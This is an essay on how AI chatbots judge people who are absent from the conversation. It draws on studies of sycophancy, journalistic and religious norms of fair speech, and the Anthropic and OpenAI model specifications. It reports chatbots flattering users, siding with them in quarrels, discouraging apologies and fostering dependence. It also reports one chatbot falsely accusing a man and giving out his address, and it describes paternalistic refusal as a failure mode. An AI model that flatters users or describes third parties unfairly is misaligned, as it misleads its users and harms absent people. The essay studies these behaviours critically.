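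The model's reply to the surgeon could say that failing to turn up without a word would be a serious lapse, and include questions about whether her brother had sent any message beforehand and what she said to him afterwards. Its reply to the brother could say that "I might have to work" is not a cancellation, that he should have checked that she had seen the message, and that the insult was wrong if it happened as he describes. If the siblings then swapped replies, neither would find a claim about themselves that they knew to be false.

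Bias toward the user can also be checked numerically. Suppose both people in each of many quarrels ask a chatbot for its opinion, and exactly one person in each quarrel is mainly at fault. Half of these users are in the right, so the chatbot's confidence that its user is in the right should average 50%. An average of 80% would be 30 points too high. In real life, the injured person may be more likely to ask for advice, which would make the correct average higher, but a test built from matched pairs can't show how much higher.

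A chatbot can argue the absent person's case if asked. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) had GPT-4o judge the narrator of a moral dilemma, with lower scores meaning more blame. GPT-4o gave an average score of 2.72 from a third-person view, 3.30 when told to imagine being the narrator, and 1.82 when told to imagine being the narrator's opponent. The surgeon could use this to hear a plausible defence of her brother, though the chatbot could only guess at Monday's warning.

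### What agreement does to the quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how such answers affect users. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the writer's conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had set up the chatbot to either endorse or disapprove of what the user had done.

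After the live chats, people who had talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a 7-point scale and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2.0 points for being in the right and 1.0 to 1.5 for repair. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

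These results show that a chatbot's verdict can affect an absent person's chances of getting an apology. Because there was no neutral group, they don't separate the effect of endorsement from the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral replies as approval.

The critical chatbot was also unfair. In a sample chat described by The Decoder, it had only the user's account but called the user's decision to exclude a brother unjustified. The forum's verdict supported the criticism in the imagined disputes, but in the live chats nobody knew who was right.

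In the study, sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. Such replies can be one-sided because of what they leave out, even if they say nothing hostile. For example, a chatbot that spends eight rounds on the surgeon's exhaustion may never ask what happened to her brother on Thursday. But participants rated only themselves and the chatbot, so we don't know whether they came to think worse of the other person.

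A follow-up, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), looked at repeated use. Given a choice, most participants preferred a sycophantic chatbot to a more balanced one because the conversation was easy and they felt understood. By the end of the study, they were nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. This could matter to the brother, because a friend of the surgeon's might know him and remember the many appointments he did keep.

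### Does favour to the user cost the other person?

Models can favour users even when the users' own words give no reason to. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) had three small open models write messages from imaginary users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". They then presented each message as the user's own and asked the model, "What is your impression of me?" The model had to choose between warm and cold, or between competent and incompetent.

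The models chose the positive word so often that their answers matched the intended traits only about half the time, no better than chance. When the question was about "the author of the following text", 62–81% of their answers about warmth were correct. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity reached 80–90%. The models had therefore encoded the difference between warm and cold messages but largely failed to use it when the user asked about "me". Versions without the later training did not necessarily lean positive, so that training may have produced the flattery.

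This is evidence that the model's judgements favour the user, but not that they are harsh towards anyone else, because both versions of the question were only about the person who wrote the message. None of the studies here measured whether a model judges an absent person more harshly as it judges the user more favourably.

The nearest test is a bet, where favouring the user means siding against someone else. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) told four models that the user and a friend had bet on the answer to a factual question, and asked who had won. The user was right in half of the prompts. All four models favoured the user when nobody else stood to lose, but in the bet, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Mistral Large overcorrected and leaned towards the friend. Models therefore don't always favour the user over another person, at least when the question has a correct answer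 and the other person can lose only a bet.

Models also often settle on an interpretation of an absent person's behaviour that the evidence doesn't support, though not always an unkind one. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash 24 ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who had been cold in two meetings. Only 9 of the 72 answers left the interpretation open. In two of the kinder answers, Gemini wrote that there was a "strong possibility" that a woman who had laughed all evening wanted another date, and Claude told a student worried about a teacher's opinion that they were "probably reading too much into it".

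The models built on the narrator's interpretation in 13 of 36 first-person cases and 7 of 36 third-person ones. That fits with sycophancy, but a difference of six answers could easily be due to chance.

In a direct test, the model would read three accounts of the missed appointment with identical facts, told by the surgeon, her brother and a neighbour with no stake in it. It would rate each sibling separately after each account. Suppose both get 5 out of 10 when the neighbour tells the story, and the surgeon gets 7 when she tells it. If her brother still gets 5, telling the story helped her without hurting him, but if he drops to 3, it also hurt him. A single verdict on who was at fault, as in the Reddit tests, can't show which of these happened.

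### When the user is telling the truth

Many people who describe mistreatment have suffered it. In the earlier example, given the wife's complaint, there was an 18% chance that her husband was cruel. Although that is too low to justify calling him cruel, it is far too high to ignore if she may be in danger. A chatbot that responded to every such complaint by suggesting excuses for the husband could lead an abused woman to doubt her own judgment.

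Models can be too gentle with absent people. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *ELEPHANT* work, gives the example of someone whose boyfriend lied and stole their medication. A human adviser wrote "End it," while GPT-4o suggested open communication and professional help. Across all the advice questions, 53% of the models' answers went no further than steps such as coping or talking, compared with 17% of the human ones. The human adviser had also heard only one side and may have been too quick to condemn the boyfriend, but GPT-4o's answer hardly suggests bias against him.

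Support can matter most to people who can't get it elsewhere. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) reports what LGBTQ+ people think of using chatbots for personal advice. One participant said that looking for affirmation as a trans man could be "long, disheartening, and even transphobic". Another warned that a chatbot "only tells you what you want to hear", which could lead to dangerous situations. If someone's family has rejected them, a chatbot that keeps explaining the family's point of view may only repeat what that person has already heard at home.

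A model can agree with such a user without being sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) calls a model sycophantic only when it moves towards the user's view and, in doing so, gives up accuracy, independent reasoning or a needed correction. If the boyfriend did steal the medication, the model gives up none of these by calling the theft serious.

Some evidence also suggests that chatbots' advice helps people on balance. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that advice from chatbots brought people's choices closer together on average and made them more accurate where there was a right answer. The researchers caution that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identities are at stake, as they could well be in a family quarrel.

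A chatbot can also believe a complaint without supporting everything the user wants to do about it. In an example from *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a landlord has ignored black mould for six months, and the tenant's daughter has developed breathing problems. The tenant plans to ruin the landlord's ratings with fake reviews from several accounts. In the recommended answer, the chatbot says the anger makes sense and suggests one honest, documented review and a report to the housing authorities. It rejects the fake reviews but makes no excuses for the landlord.

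For quarrels like the siblings', the most useful advice may be to ask the other person what happened. *ASIDE* cites research in which, across 25 experiments, people understood someone more accurately after asking for that person's perspective, but not after being told to imagine it. The surgeon would probably learn more from one call to her brother than from a chatbot's speculation about him. But confronting a violent partner could be dangerous, so a chatbot should check whether the user is safe before suggesting such a conversation.

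## What an assistant owes to the person it describes

People can't correct a description they aren't there to hear, whether it is what the surgeon tells a chatbot about her brother or the paragraph a hospital administrator reads about her. Whether either description is unfair depends partly on what an assistant owes to people who are not its users. Philosophers, encyclopedia editors, journalists and rabbis have worked on versions of this question, mostly for human speakers, and their answers would lead to quite different paragraphs about the surgeon.

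### Truth and proportion

The least demanding answer is that an assistant owes people only true statements. This standard is easy to check, and it rules out invented crimes. But the profile of four true sentences about the sanction would pass. A defender of the standard could reply that the profile is untrue in effect, because it implies that nothing else about her matters. But the defender would then be abandoning the standard by judging the impression the facts leave as well as the facts themselves.

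A more demanding answer is that each fact's prominence should fit its importance, age and certainty. A description of the surgeon might then read: "She has operated for twenty-two years with slightly better results than average and has trained many of the region's younger surgeons. In her ninth year the medical board sanctioned her for altering a patient's notes." This seems fair, although 40% of the words describe a single act. Word count is a poor measure of proportion because an unusual act takes about as many words to describe as a routine career.

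The date of the sanction belongs in the paragraph because it is evidence about whether she falsified notes habitually. Suppose that after the sanction there was a 50% chance that she did, and that the board has a 10% chance of catching a habitual falsifier each year. A habitual falsifier would then go the next thirteen years undetected about 25% of the time, while an honest surgeon would always have a clean record. Thirteen clean years would therefore lower the probability that she is a habitual falsifier from 50% to about 20%. If the board catches only 2% of falsifiers a year, the probability falls only to 43%. An old offence therefore deserves less weight mainly when someone would have noticed a new one.

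Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons requires editors to remove a contentious claim about a living person without waiting for discussion if it has no reliable source. If several reliable sources document a relevant allegation against a public figure, it belongs in the article even if the person objects. In the policy's example, a politician denies an affair that major newspapers have reported, and the article should report the allegation without stating that the affair happened. For people who are not well known, editors should seriously consider leaving out any accusation of a crime unless a court has convicted the person.

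Distinguishing public figures from other people partly addresses the worry that fairness to the people described will whitewash the powerful. A minister can't use the policy to remove a well-documented scandal. A proportionate description also doesn't need equal amounts of praise and blame. An assistant is likely to whitewash someone when it treats balance as a quota and looks for something nice to add.

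The policy is less helpful in the surgeon's case. Her sanction is a formal finding, so the rule about accusations doesn't exclude it, but Wikipedia would probably have no article about her. Editors can decide that a person's life is not a suitable subject for an encyclopedia, whereas a chatbot that is asked about her has to answer or decline.

### A chance to reply

Courts and newspapers have long held that nobody should condemn a person without hearing from them. Under the code of ethics of the Society of Professional Journalists, an American body, reporters should diligently seek out the subjects of their stories and give them a chance to respond to criticism or allegations of wrongdoing. The British Editors' Code, which many newspapers follow, provides only for a fair opportunity to reply to significant inaccuracies, when reasonably called for. A reporter who wrote the four-sentence profile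 of the surgeon would have to approach her under the American code, but the British clause would not entitle her to a reply because every sentence is accurate.

There is also a philosophical case for the reply. *How can beliefs wrong* (2020) proposes that people who reason together can wrong one another by failing to meet a standard of mutual answerability. On this view, the administrator should treat the surgeon as someone who can explain what she did, as well as someone whose future conduct he wants to predict. This demand makes more sense for him than for a chatbot, which usually can't meet her.

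An assistant with access to email could write to the woman it is describing, but this would reveal that the hospital was considering her and turn a thirty-second request into one that takes days. It could more easily include a reply she has already given. If she told the board that she had corrected an honest mistake and failed to mark the correction, the paragraph could include her explanation and note that the board rejected it. If she never commented publicly, the assistant should not invent a defence, which would be as false as an invented crime. It could tell the administrator that it has only the board's account and suggest that he ask her at the interview.

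Representing both sides can produce false balance. The board heard evidence and reached a finding, so her denial doesn't make the matter an open question. Wikipedia's policy handles this fairly well. Editors are expected to report a denial, but they don't have to give it the same weight as the evidence.

A harder problem is that powerful people have more replies on record. An executive accused of fraud has press officers who publish a response within hours, and may also have pages of favourable material that search engines can find. The surgeon may have said nothing for thirteen years on a lawyer's advice. If assistants included whatever replies they found, they would give the most protection to the people who need it least. Assistants can reduce this imbalance by treating a published reply as a claim like any other and not treating silence as an admission.

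### True statements that do harm

Jewish law goes further than the press codes, because it treats a damaging statement about someone as a wrong even when it is true. The Hebrew term for such a statement is *lashon hara*, "evil speech", and false slander has a separate name. In 1873 Rabbi Israel Meir Kagan published the best-known code of these laws, *Chofetz Chaim*. It permits people to tell others about a wrong one person has done to another, but only if seven conditions are met.

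A speaker who describes someone's wrongdoing must have seen or verified it, and must think carefully about whether it was really wrong. They should first approach the wrongdoer privately. They must not exaggerate, must intend to help, and must use a less damaging method if one would work. What they say must not cause the wrongdoer more harm than a court would have imposed.

Some of these conditions don't suit an assistant. It can't speak to the surgeon privately or reliably find out whether the administrator means well. But it can check the board's decision and avoid exaggeration. The limit on harm is the most interesting condition, because a profile can be true and proportionate and still do too much harm. Suppose the board suspended the surgeon for three months. If every hospital reads the profile and turns her down because of it for the next ten years, her punishment is far greater than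 the one the board imposed, even if every fact in the profile has the right prominence.

Such restraint could protect dangerous people. If the surgeon were still altering notes, silence would put patients at risk. But the same verse of Leviticus (19:16) that forbids carrying tales also forbids standing idly by when a neighbour's life is in danger, so a warning can be a duty. The Talmud also considers how the listener should respond, using the story of Gedaliah, the governor of Judah in the book of Jeremiah. Gedaliah hears that a man named Ishmael plans to kill him, but he dismisses the report as a lie, and Ishmael kills him. The Talmud concludes that one should not accept such a report as true but should still take precautions.

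Decision theory supports this separation of belief from precaution. An act is worth taking when the probability that the accusation is true exceeds this threshold:

threshold = cost of acting if it is false / (cost of acting if it is false + cost of not acting if it is true)

Suppose that calling an honest person dishonest is nine times as bad as failing to call out a dishonest one. The threshold for calling someone dishonest is then a 90% probability that they are. The person in the earlier example who stole once and returned a wallet reached only 87%, so an assistant should describe the theft without calling the person dishonest. The threshold for suggesting a precaution can be much lower. If overlooking a cruel husband is nine times as bad as suggesting unnecessary safety measures, the threshold for suggesting them is 10%. The 18% probability from the wife's complaint is above that threshold,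 though well below the 90% one.

The administrator could check a sample of the surgeon's recent notes against other hospital records. This would be a very small burden on her if she is honest, and if she isn't, it would protect patients better than an adjective in a profile. An assistant that suggests this check gives a useful warning without claiming to know what she is like now.

The harm values in these examples are invented, and people will disagree about them. Someone who has lost a relative to a negligent surgeon might set the threshold for a harsh description at 50% or lower. The formula can help identify such disagreements but can't resolve them.

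### Whether a belief can wrong someone

All the rules so far concern what people say. The philosopher Rima Basu, in *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, argues that we can also wrong people by what we believe about them. In her opening example, a guest at a restaurant after a conference is returning from the restroom when another diner, Jim, mistakes the guest for a waiter and complains that he ordered his water fifteen minutes ago. Jim's remark is rude, but Basu thinks the belief behind it can wrong the guest too, even if most people walking between those tables are waiters.

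In another case, which Basu developed with Mark Schroeder, a recovering alcoholic comes home from a reception, proud of not drinking. A speaker had spilled wine on the person's sleeve, and their spouse smells it and concludes that they have relapsed. The spouse has decent evidence, but the conclusion hurts, and an apology would seem appropriate.

In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu (2021) distinguishes two views that are easy to confuse. Moral encroachment is the view that morality affects whether a belief is justified. For example, evidence that is enough to justify believing a stranger is a teacher may not be enough to justify believing the stranger is a thief. Doxastic wronging is the view that a belief can wrong the person it is about, because our relationships partly consist of what we believe about each other. The threshold formula resembles moral encroachment, but it applies to acts,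 such as writing a verdict, so someone can use it without accepting any moral limit on belief.

Other philosophers disagree with Basu. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* points out that someone who commits a logical fallacy has done something wrong as a thinker but typically owes nobody an apology. Osborne, in *What do we epistemically owe to each other*, replies to Basu that we can owe each other something as thinkers without having to break the ordinary rules of evidence. In the restaurant case, for instance, a critic could fault Jim for carelessness, since one look at the guest's conference badge might have corrected him.

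Even if Basu is right, believing that the surgeon altered the notes would not wrong her, because the board established that she did. An assistant risks wronging her when it draws conclusions that go beyond the record, such as that she is still dishonest, or that she left a hospital before an inspection because she had something to hide. If it bases those conclusions on what is usual among surgeons like her, it is in a similar position to Jim.

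Basu's view also bears on the experiment in which GPT-4o and Claude condemned someone for using the number of men and women in medicine to guess who was the doctor. If a belief can wrong someone even when the probabilities support it, that condemnation is more defensible than the charge of hypocrisy suggests. But the models had reasoned the same way, so the same criticism would apply to them.

The dispute over whether beliefs alone can wrong people matters less for assistants than one might expect. A model acts when it writes a paragraph, ranks job applicants or recommends against hiring someone, whether or not it has beliefs. The surgeon can therefore object to the writing of the paragraph as an act. Even philosophers who think beliefs alone can't wrong people have no reason to deny that a careless description can.

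### Loyalty to the user

An assistant might also owe its user some loyalty that it doesn't owe to other people. The philosophers Sarah Stroud and Simon Keller argue that friendship requires something similar. In Stroud's example, someone tells you that your friend Sam slept with a person and then cruelly never returned their calls. Stroud thinks a good friend will look for a kinder interpretation and be slower to believe the story than a neutral listener would be. In Keller's example, Eric's friend Rebecca writes poetry, and he ought to be open to seeing it as she does, even though this gives him no evidence that it is good.

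*Friendship and Epistemic Norms* (2013) summarises other philosophers' shared claim that a good friend's duties can conflict with the norms for forming beliefs. Warman (2019) defends limited partiality in *The Epistemology and Ethics of Epistemic Partiality in Friendship*, describing it as requiring more evidence before we think badly of a friend and less before we think well of them.

Giving a friend the benefit of the doubt is partly ordinary good reasoning. Someone who has seen Sam be kind for ten years has good evidence of Sam's character, and should give a single rumour less weight than a stranger would. An assistant that started talking to a user ten minutes ago has no such evidence. To favour the user, it would need the stronger partiality that Stroud and Keller defend, which goes beyond the evidence.

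It is also hard to think better of one person in a dispute without thinking worse of the other. A friend who doubts the story about Sam has to suppose that the person who told it was wrong or that the abandoned lover exaggerated. If the surgeon's assistant believes she would never humiliate her brother in front of his children, it has to believe he is lying or mistaken.

People usually accept it when a woman's friends take her side against her brother, partly because he has friends of his own. But he may well use the same chatbot as his sister, and a chatbot that sides with whoever is using it will tell each of them that the other is to blame, as models often do already. Lawyers take sides too, but in court each side has a lawyer and a judge hears both, while a family quarrel has no judge.

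Loyalty seems more defensible when it affects how hard an assistant works for its user. The assistant can spend an hour on the surgeon's problem and none on her brother's, help her prepare for a hard conversation, and care whether she sleeps, all without lowering its standard of evidence for blaming him.

She can also ask for a text that openly takes her side. If she wants a short biography for a hospital's website, readers will expect her to present herself favourably, so an assistant can reasonably leave out the sanction. But if she asks for help with a job application that has a question about past sanctions, leaving hers out would deceive the employer.

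### What developers ask of their models

Developers have to choose among these positions when they train a model. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They use the term "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts, such as users and the companies that build products on it. Claude should take account of other people's interests but not their instructions. They compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others. In this comparison, the surgeon is a neighbour whom those codes protect.

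The honesty rules in Anthropic's constitution give the surgeon some protection. Claude should never create a false impression, including through technically true statements or selective emphasis. The four-sentence profile would fail this test, so the constitution requires much more than true statements. The rules also prohibit deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy. An assistant that wrote only that the surgeon had "faced some professional challenges" would therefore break them by being too kind.

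But Claude owes this honesty to the user, here the administrator, and the surgeon benefits only because he should not be misled. If he already knows her whole record and wants a slanted profile to send to a colleague, Claude doesn't deceive him by writing one. Askell and Carlsmith leave such cases to the rules about avoiding harm, and they separately say Claude shouldn't help someone "make defamatory claims about real people." A slanted but accurate profile would probably not count as defamatory, so Claude would have to weigh the harm against the benefit.

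Askell and Carlsmith list privacy and the "equal and fair treatment of all individuals" among the values for Claude to weigh, alongside a dozen others, including education and access to information, in no particular order. They hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what someone asks it to do. If the administrator asks who the surgeon is and Claude opens with the sanction, the emphasis is Claude's own choice. If he asks for the best arguments against hiring her, he knows the answer will be one-sided. The hiring committee may not know that if he forwards the list, so a line explaining that it is one-sided by request would help later readers.

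When someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently, Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have helped, but it may be kind by stressing that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time. This is harmless because no one else is involved. But if the surgeon asks whether she caused the quarrel with her brother, gently stressing how exhausted she was could leave her with a worse view of him.

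OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, announced a version organised around five values, including minimising harm and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Following those norms could mean applying some of the older rules. For example, a model that helps a reporter write a profile might remind the reporter to seek a reply, because journalists' norms require it.

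The new version also changes how OpenAI explains its root-level rules, which users and developers can't override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the new one puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information and breaking the law. He thinks the change is for the worse. It may be an improvement for people outside the conversation, such as the surgeon, because OpenAI had promised in its *Model Spec* (2025) to protect people's privacy "in their interactions with AI", and she isn't interacting with the AI. But privacy protection wouldn't help her much, since medical boards often publish their sanctions.

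The Model Spec's discussion of paternalism is more relevant to the surgeon's quarrel with her brother. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model undermines a person's agency when it privately decides what they "really" want, and gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention that possibility, but the user decides whether to send the email. If the surgeon wants to write to her brother in anger, an assistant following this advice could mention once that it has only her side of the story, and then help with the email. Refusing to help until she had considered his feelings, or softening the message without telling her, would be paternalistic.

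She might also begin by asking how to deal with "my unreliable brother". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Her brother's unreliability is such a premise, since one missed appointment hardly proves it. An assistant can respond to what happened on Thursday without calling him unreliable.

Longer memory makes this more important. The October version adds a section on using past conversations and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. A stored note that the surgeon was furious with her brother in March is good evidence of how she felt then, but poor evidence about him. It would be unfair to let it influence an answer about him in November, when they may have made up.

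These documents leave the surgeon's case mostly to the model's judgment. Attending to "those affected" doesn't settle whether the sanction belongs in the first sentence or the last, how many years should pass before it counts for less, or what to do when her explanation is missing. Examples where reasonable people disagree about what to write could help, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

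The documents also don't describe how models behave in practice. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports, and Askell and Carlsmith make a similar admission about Claude. Users also keep some of the responsibility. The administrator, for example, still has to give the surgeon a fair hearing, whatever the chatbot wrote. OpenAI reminds users in its *Usage policies* (2026) that its rules do not replace their professional duties or ethical obligations.

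### Who asks, about whom, and for how many readers

The purpose of a request changes which facts matter. The administrator needs to know about the sanction because he is deciding whether to trust her with patients and their records. A patient choosing a surgeon has nearly as strong a claim to know. A medical student who asks who developed the region's training programme doesn't need to know about it, and mentioning the altered notes in the answer would be as odd as mentioning the surgeon's divorce. An assistant can give these people different answers without being inconsistent, provided it would tell the student about the sanction if asked.

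Anyone can falsely claim to be an administrator. How much this matters depends on what information the person would get. The board's decision may already be on a public website, so an assistant risks little by believing the claim. It should be far more careful with the surgeon's home address, because no stated purpose makes it safe to give to a stranger. Copilot gave out Martin Bernklau's address along with its false accusations about him, and the address might have been more dangerous than the accusations.

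Public status matters for a similar reason. People who hold power over others have less of a claim to silence about how they use it, and they can usually make themselves heard if a description is wrong. But very few people are public in every part of their lives. The surgeon's public role is limited to her work, which includes her sanction but not the quarrel over her father's appointment, even if her brother has complained about it on a website that a chatbot can search. A similar distinction applies between a minister's misuse of public money and the same minister's teenage shoplifting.

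An unfair paragraph does more damage if a million people read it, but a fair warning also does more good, so a large audience is a reason to be accurate rather than lenient. A better reason for extra care is that a single model repeats its mistakes. Suppose the surgeon applies to ten hospitals, and each consults a different referee who has a 30% chance of being unfairly harsh. If the referees judge independently, the chance that all ten are harsh is about six in a million. If the hospitals all consult one model with the same 30% chance of being harsh, and it is either always or never harsh about her, the chance that all ten get a harsh judgment is 30%.

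Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and making everyone think alike, because it talks to so many people at once. This suggests keeping facts about a person separate from judgments of them. Administrators who read that the board sanctioned her thirteen years ago can still reach different decisions, and some may ask her what happened. If they read that she is untrustworthy, they are more likely to reach the same decision, and she may never learn why she got no interviews.
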